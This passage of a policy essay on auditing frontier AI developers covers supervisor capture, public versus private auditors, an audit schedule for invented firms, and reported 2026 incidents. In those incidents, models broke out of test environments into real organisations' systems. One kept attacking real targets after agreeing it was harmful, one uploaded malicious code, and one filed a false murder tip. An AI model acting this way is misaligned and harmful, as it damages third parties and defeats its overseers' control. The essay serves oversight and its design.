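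One cause is money, because a supervisor who hopes for a job at an AI company, at several times a government salary, has a reason not to annoy it. The other cause is social. People who spend every day with a company's staff, and admire them, can come to share their view of which risks matter. Embedded evaluators from a private organisation would face both pressures too.

Banking and nuclear regulators have developed several safeguards, and an AI regulator could adopt most of them:

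- Supervisors move to a different company at least every five years.
- They wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised.
- They do some of their work away from the company's offices.
- Other agencies or outside experts review their judgments.
- Someone on the team has the task of arguing against its conclusions.

When supervisors rotate out after five years, they take with them the knowledge that justified a dedicated team. Moving one or two people at a time would preserve more of it. The waiting period may also deter good candidates, because almost every well-paid job in the field is at a supervised company.

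Horizontal examinations, in which one team reviews the same issue at every company, are particularly promising for AI. A team could spend a month asking all six developers how they monitor the agents that edit their own code. If five could show that they had tested their monitoring with planted misbehaviour and the sixth could not, the sixth company's regular supervisors would have to explain why they had accepted this. The comparison would reveal captured supervisors as well as weak assurance, and needs only a handful of companies.

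Besides capture, Wills warns that supervisors may use their powers arbitrarily or too aggressively, that their duties may spread to less serious matters, and that attackers may target them for the secrets they hold. Requiring supervisors to examine a model's weights on the company's premises, without taking a copy, would reduce that last risk.

### Choosing public or private auditors

Amodei would accept either government evaluators or licensed private ones, while Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) critiques another proposed framework for frontier AI, which assumes a new industry of private assessors. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent.

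The number of companies to be audited is one criterion for choosing between private auditors and a government team. A private market works best with many clients, because an auditor can then afford to lose one over an honest report. With only five or six, each client may provide a fifth of an auditor's income, whereas a government team doesn't depend on keeping clients.

Concerns about capacity support the opposite conclusion. In the framework that the institute criticised, CAISI must evaluate each model before release, but it can't block the release, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. In practice, an understaffed agency would check every company less, including the careless ones. Private auditors can pay more than a government, so they could add capacity quickly if the skilled people exist. If not, private and public auditors would only compete for the same few people.

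Whether a private team or the government should do the work also depends on the task. A licensed private team can do technical work such as testing whether a monitoring system catches planted attacks. The government should decide whether to block a release, because that decision involves judging how much risk the public should bear, and the company should be able to challenge it through a fair process. Government staff are also better suited to tests that require classified knowledge of weapons.

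Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit to oversee private auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, impose waiting periods on people moving between auditors and developers in either direction, and standardise contracts so that a company can't shop for a lenient auditor.

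A mixed arrangement seems best for the next few years. Private auditors would do most of the testing, while a small public team would choose and check the auditors and decide how closely to examine each company. Only the public team would make that last decision, because a private auditor might offer to recommend a lighter audit to win a client's contract.

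## How far should a good record count for a frontier AI developer?

A public team that decides how closely to examine each developer will have to defend its choices, especially to the developers that get more auditors. A published schedule makes that easier. The schedule below is an illustration, with invented numbers and three invented developers of frontier models. Alder has strong internal assurance that outsiders have tested, Birch has weak assurance, and Cedar is a newcomer with no record.

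### A schedule for three developers

| | Alder (strong) | Birch (weak) | Cedar (no record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 person-weeks a year | Same | Same |
| Routine update | 1 person-week, after release | 5 person-weeks, before release | As Birch |
| Much more capable model | 40 person-weeks, before internal use | 60 person-weeks, before internal use | As Birch |
| After a serious event | Moves to Birch's terms | Stops the activity until an auditor has tested the fix | As Birch |
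| To earn or regain Alder's terms | Two clean audits | Four clean audits in a row | Two clean audits |

The baseline is two audits a year, plus a one-in-twelve chance each month of a one-day surprise visit. After a routine update at Alder, such as the monthly retraining of a filter, the auditor confirms that the change was routine and reruns a few of the company's tests. When Alder builds a much more capable model, the auditor repeats a random sample of the company's tests and adds new ones for dangerous capabilities. At Birch and Cedar, the auditor runs nearly every test afresh.

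A good record counts for less when the work is new, as in the British aviation table. In a year with ten routine updates and one much more capable model, Alder gets 150 person-weeks of auditing and the others get 210. Alder's record reduces the auditing by 80% for each update but by only a third for the new model.

Four events tighten scrutiny on the day the regulator learns of them:

- A model acts on systems outside its authorised scope.
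- Managers release a model against the safety team's written objection.
- The internal assurance team loses its head or a third of its staff.
- The company fails to report a serious incident within 72 hours of discovering it.

After any of the first three, Alder moves to Birch's terms only in the affected area. After a failure to report, it moves to those terms in all areas, because the lighter treatment depends on Alder's own account of which updates are routine.

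Scrutiny loosens more slowly than it tightens. An audit counts as clean only if the auditor finds no serious fault that the company had missed and the internal team catches all 14 planted faults. Birch needs four such audits, about two years' worth, to show that its improvement has lasted. Cedar has no bad record to overcome, so it could qualify about six months after its first audit.

### Testing the schedule on the 2026 break-ins

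In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, the agents exploited an unknown flaw to get online. In most of the other cases, the models were attacking fictional companies in exercises by Irregular, a testing firm, and a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites a source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

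Suppose Anthropic had been on Alder's terms in January, when the earliest of its four known incidents occurred. Stricter terms for updates would have made little difference, because the fault was in a supplier's test environment. Even auditors carrying out the baseline checks could have missed it if they had looked only at Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company overlooked evaluations in its spring security drive, particularly those run by third parties, and that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

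An inspector could easily have done the missing check by trying to open an outside website from inside the test machine. The schedule should therefore extend the baseline to every place where an unreleased model runs, including suppliers' machines. Even with that change, the chance of a surprise visit in the six months between January and July would have been only 41%, and the inspector would also have had to pick the right machine.

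A developer's good record with earlier models may be weak evidence of how its next model will behave. In the most serious incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the model uploaded malicious code to a public software library. Anthropic found that its pre-release audit had given no warning of misconduct this severe. It then built a simulation of the incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while the rates for seven other Claude models ranged from 12% to 39%. The simulation is designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, but the gap shows that models from the same company can behave very differently.

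A decision during training probably contributed. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls removing the exercises a mistake. An auditor who relied on Anthropic's test results would probably have accepted the decision. Spending 60 person-weeks instead of 40 might not have helped either, unless someone had thought to test an impossible task with mixed signals about whether the targets were real.

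Britain's AISI also had an incident with the same model. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 test runs but 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and it acknowledged that it hadn't reconsidered this choice quickly enough as models improved.

For its October report, AISI replayed the incident with an edited summary of what the model had done so far. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. In Anthropic's separate replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks,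 targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Under the schedule, AISI's findings would lead to closer scrutiny of how Mythos 5 behaves, but they aren't evidence about Anthropic's containment, because AISI ran the test. They also show that extra testing can itself be risky. Sending more testers to Birch would give a model more chances to escape, so outside testers need to meet the same isolation rules as developers.

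The break-ins also show a weakness in setting each company's audit schedule separately. When one developer finds a fault in a shared supplier's system, the regulator should audit that supplier's other clients more closely too, until each has searched its own records.

### Separate scores for candour and control

Irregular's misconfiguration caused incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. OpenAI announced its own in early August, and those at the other three came to light in very different ways.

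| Developer | How it found out | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review found three incidents on 24 July | It published them on 30 July |
| Meta | Irregular told it | It confirmed a press report on 5 August |
| Google | Irregular told it in late July | It confirmed a press report on 18 September |

If a regulator gave each developer one overall score, Anthropic might gain a point for disclosing a containment failure and lose one for the failure itself. Its score and its audits would stay the same, even though the regulator now knew about the failure. A developer that kept the same failure secret would also keep its score, as long as nobody found out.

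With separate scores, the control score falls and the candour score can rise. The control score determines how deeply auditors test the safeguards. The candour score determines how many of the company's reports and logs they check against the original files, and how much of any fine the regulator waives. A developer must score high on both to get Alder's terms. A frank company with poor controls still gets Birch's depth of testing, although the auditor can save time by starting from the company's own list of faults.

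Anthropic would do well on candour for its handling of three incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day its review began and notified the affected organisations four days later. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins, so regulators might not have learned of them without Anthropic's disclosure.

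OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident probably helped other developers as well. Anthropic began its review after that disclosure. According to Anthropic, Irregular didn't know about the misconfiguration until the review uncovered it, and Irregular alerted the other developers in late July. This is a good reason to reward disclosure even when the failure was serious.

Meta's case is harder to score. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta confirmed the incident while still investigating it, and promised a full retrospective. A regulator could leave Meta's candour score unchanged until the retrospective appears.

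Google made sure the three affected organisations knew, but TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) notes that it made no public disclosure when Irregular informed it. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. It pointed out that Gemini had stopped in all three cases after identifying the targets as real.

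That is a weak reason for silence, because Gemini had already broken in and the containment had failed. The stops may also be less reassuring than they look. In July, Anthropic described an internal research model that had ended its own attack. When the company replayed the run from various points, the model usually kept attacking, and Anthropic concluded that the original stop might have been lucky. Google's model may be more reliable, but three stops without replays aren't enough to establish that.

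Google's silence should lower its candour score somewhat, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as a breach, because Google had no duty to disclose. The schedule would require developers to tell the regulator within 72 hours, but public disclosure could wait until the affected organisations were secure.

A candour score also has to allow for honest mistakes. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it withdrew that judgement and wrote that it had relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. A company shouldn't lose candour points for correcting an early account, or companies will wait months to publish anything. The error does count against the quality of Anthropic's first analysis, but that should be assessed under control.

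Searching harder for incidents can also make a company's record look worse. A wider review of Anthropic's transcripts found attempts to break into or meddle with US government websites, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. In one case, a model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. A developer that never searched its transcripts would have a cleaner record. Auditors should therefore record how much each company searched, and run the same search on a random sample of every company's transcripts before comparing the companies.

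Anthropic resumed external cybersecurity tests by the end of August, with new isolation and monitoring rules for its partners. The schedule would allow such a quick restart if an outsider had tested the new defences. But Anthropic would need two clean audits to get lighter checks on containment again, because a developer can easily behave well for a month after a public embarrassment.

### A clean record and rare catastrophes

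Suppose Alder has released 20 models without a catastrophe. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the chance of one is still about 14% per release, even if all the releases were alike. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 releases without a catastrophe. The bound also doesn't apply to a much more capable model, because that model isn't like the earlier ones.

This objection is right about records that show only that no disaster has happened. But Alder's terms depend on things that happen often enough to be counted, such as planted faults and mismatches between the company's test results and the auditor's. Less serious incidents also help. AISI saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which is far more informative than another year without a catastrophe.

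But some catastrophes may come without smaller incidents first. A model could help someone build a biological weapon on the first serious attempt, and good control in ordinary hacking tests would be weak evidence about that risk. A good record shouldn't reduce the testing of a new model for such dangers at all. Alder's saving of 20 person-weeks should come from other parts of the review.

### Six companies are too few to calibrate a rating

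A bank regulator can check whether highly rated banks fail less often, but an AI regulator with only six developers to compare can't learn much this way. Suppose it rates three as strong and three as weak, and the next year all three weak ones have a serious incident and no strong one does. Even if the ratings were worthless, three incidents would fall on the three weak developers by chance one time in 20. If only two developers had incidents, both would be weak ones by chance one time in five.

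The 2026 incidents are also hard to use as evidence about each developer, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had break-ins through a mistake by the same supplier, Irregular. The incidents are closer to one observation about Irregular than to four about the developers.

The regulator can get more data by rating individual controls. Before each audit, its staff could write down what share of planted faults they expect each control to catch, then compare the forecasts with the results. Six developers with 40 controls each would provide 240 comparisons a year. Controls at one company often share staff and software, so the comparisons would give less information than 240 independent ones, but they would soon show whether the rating team was consistently too generous.

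This still wouldn't show whether the ratings predict catastrophes. The regulator should therefore use a few broad categories, as the schedule does, and present them as judgements, because a score such as 83 out of 100 would imply more precision than anyone can justify.

### Newcomers pay for having no past

Cedar gets 60 more person-weeks of auditing than Alder in the example year, although it has done nothing wrong. At an assumed $10,000 per person-week, the extra auditing costs Cedar $600,000. Cedar also has to wait for an auditor before each routine update, and those delays could hurt a young company more than the expense. If Alder helped design the schedule, Cedar would have reason to suspect Alder's motives.

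The regulator can remove much of this disadvantage without trusting Cedar sooner. A levy on all developers could pay for the extra audits until Cedar has had its first two, and auditors could promise to review its routine updates within a few days. The regulator should also let Cedar qualify by passing tests instead of waiting years, since a new company with an excellent internal team can catch 14 planted faults as well as an old one can.

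Some inequality would remain, since Alder can release a routine update today and Cedar can't. I would accept that for frontier models, because the alternatives are to trust an untested company or to give up the savings at Alder. The inequality would be much harder to justify for small companies that adapt someone else's model, and the schedule shouldn't apply to them.

### A baseline that nobody can staff

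In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed this but argued that six people can't audit a frontier lab. He predicted that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He said he had seen small teams make real discoveries in the areas they reached, but he called the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

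The illustrative baseline of 100 person-weeks is smaller than that. It amounts to just over two auditors per company, if each works 45 weeks a year. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI would use about as much time on a single family of risks. Even so, auditing six developers would take 13 or 14 people for the baseline alone, and 20 to 28 for the whole schedule, depending on the developers' ratings.

Those auditors are hard to find. METR has already examined OpenAI's monitoring and agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and AISI has also asked it for an outside review. Hiring the same few people for every job would leave them little time for each one, and any blind spot they have would affect the whole industry.

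A regulator short of auditors would do better to narrow its baseline than to make it shallower. For example, it could test containment, safeguards against biological weapons and internal monitoring thoroughly, and list everything else as unchecked. A shallow baseline produces weak evidence, so the regulator would find it harder to show that a company deserves Alder's terms when it has the most reason to put more companies on them.

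The regulator could also make developers wait until an auditor is free before putting a much more capable model into use. A shortage of auditors would then delay the developer instead of weakening the audit. Developers would have a strong reason to pay for training more auditors, but they would also press the regulator to accept quicker audits. A legal minimum of 40 person-weeks for each such model would help the regulator resist that pressure.
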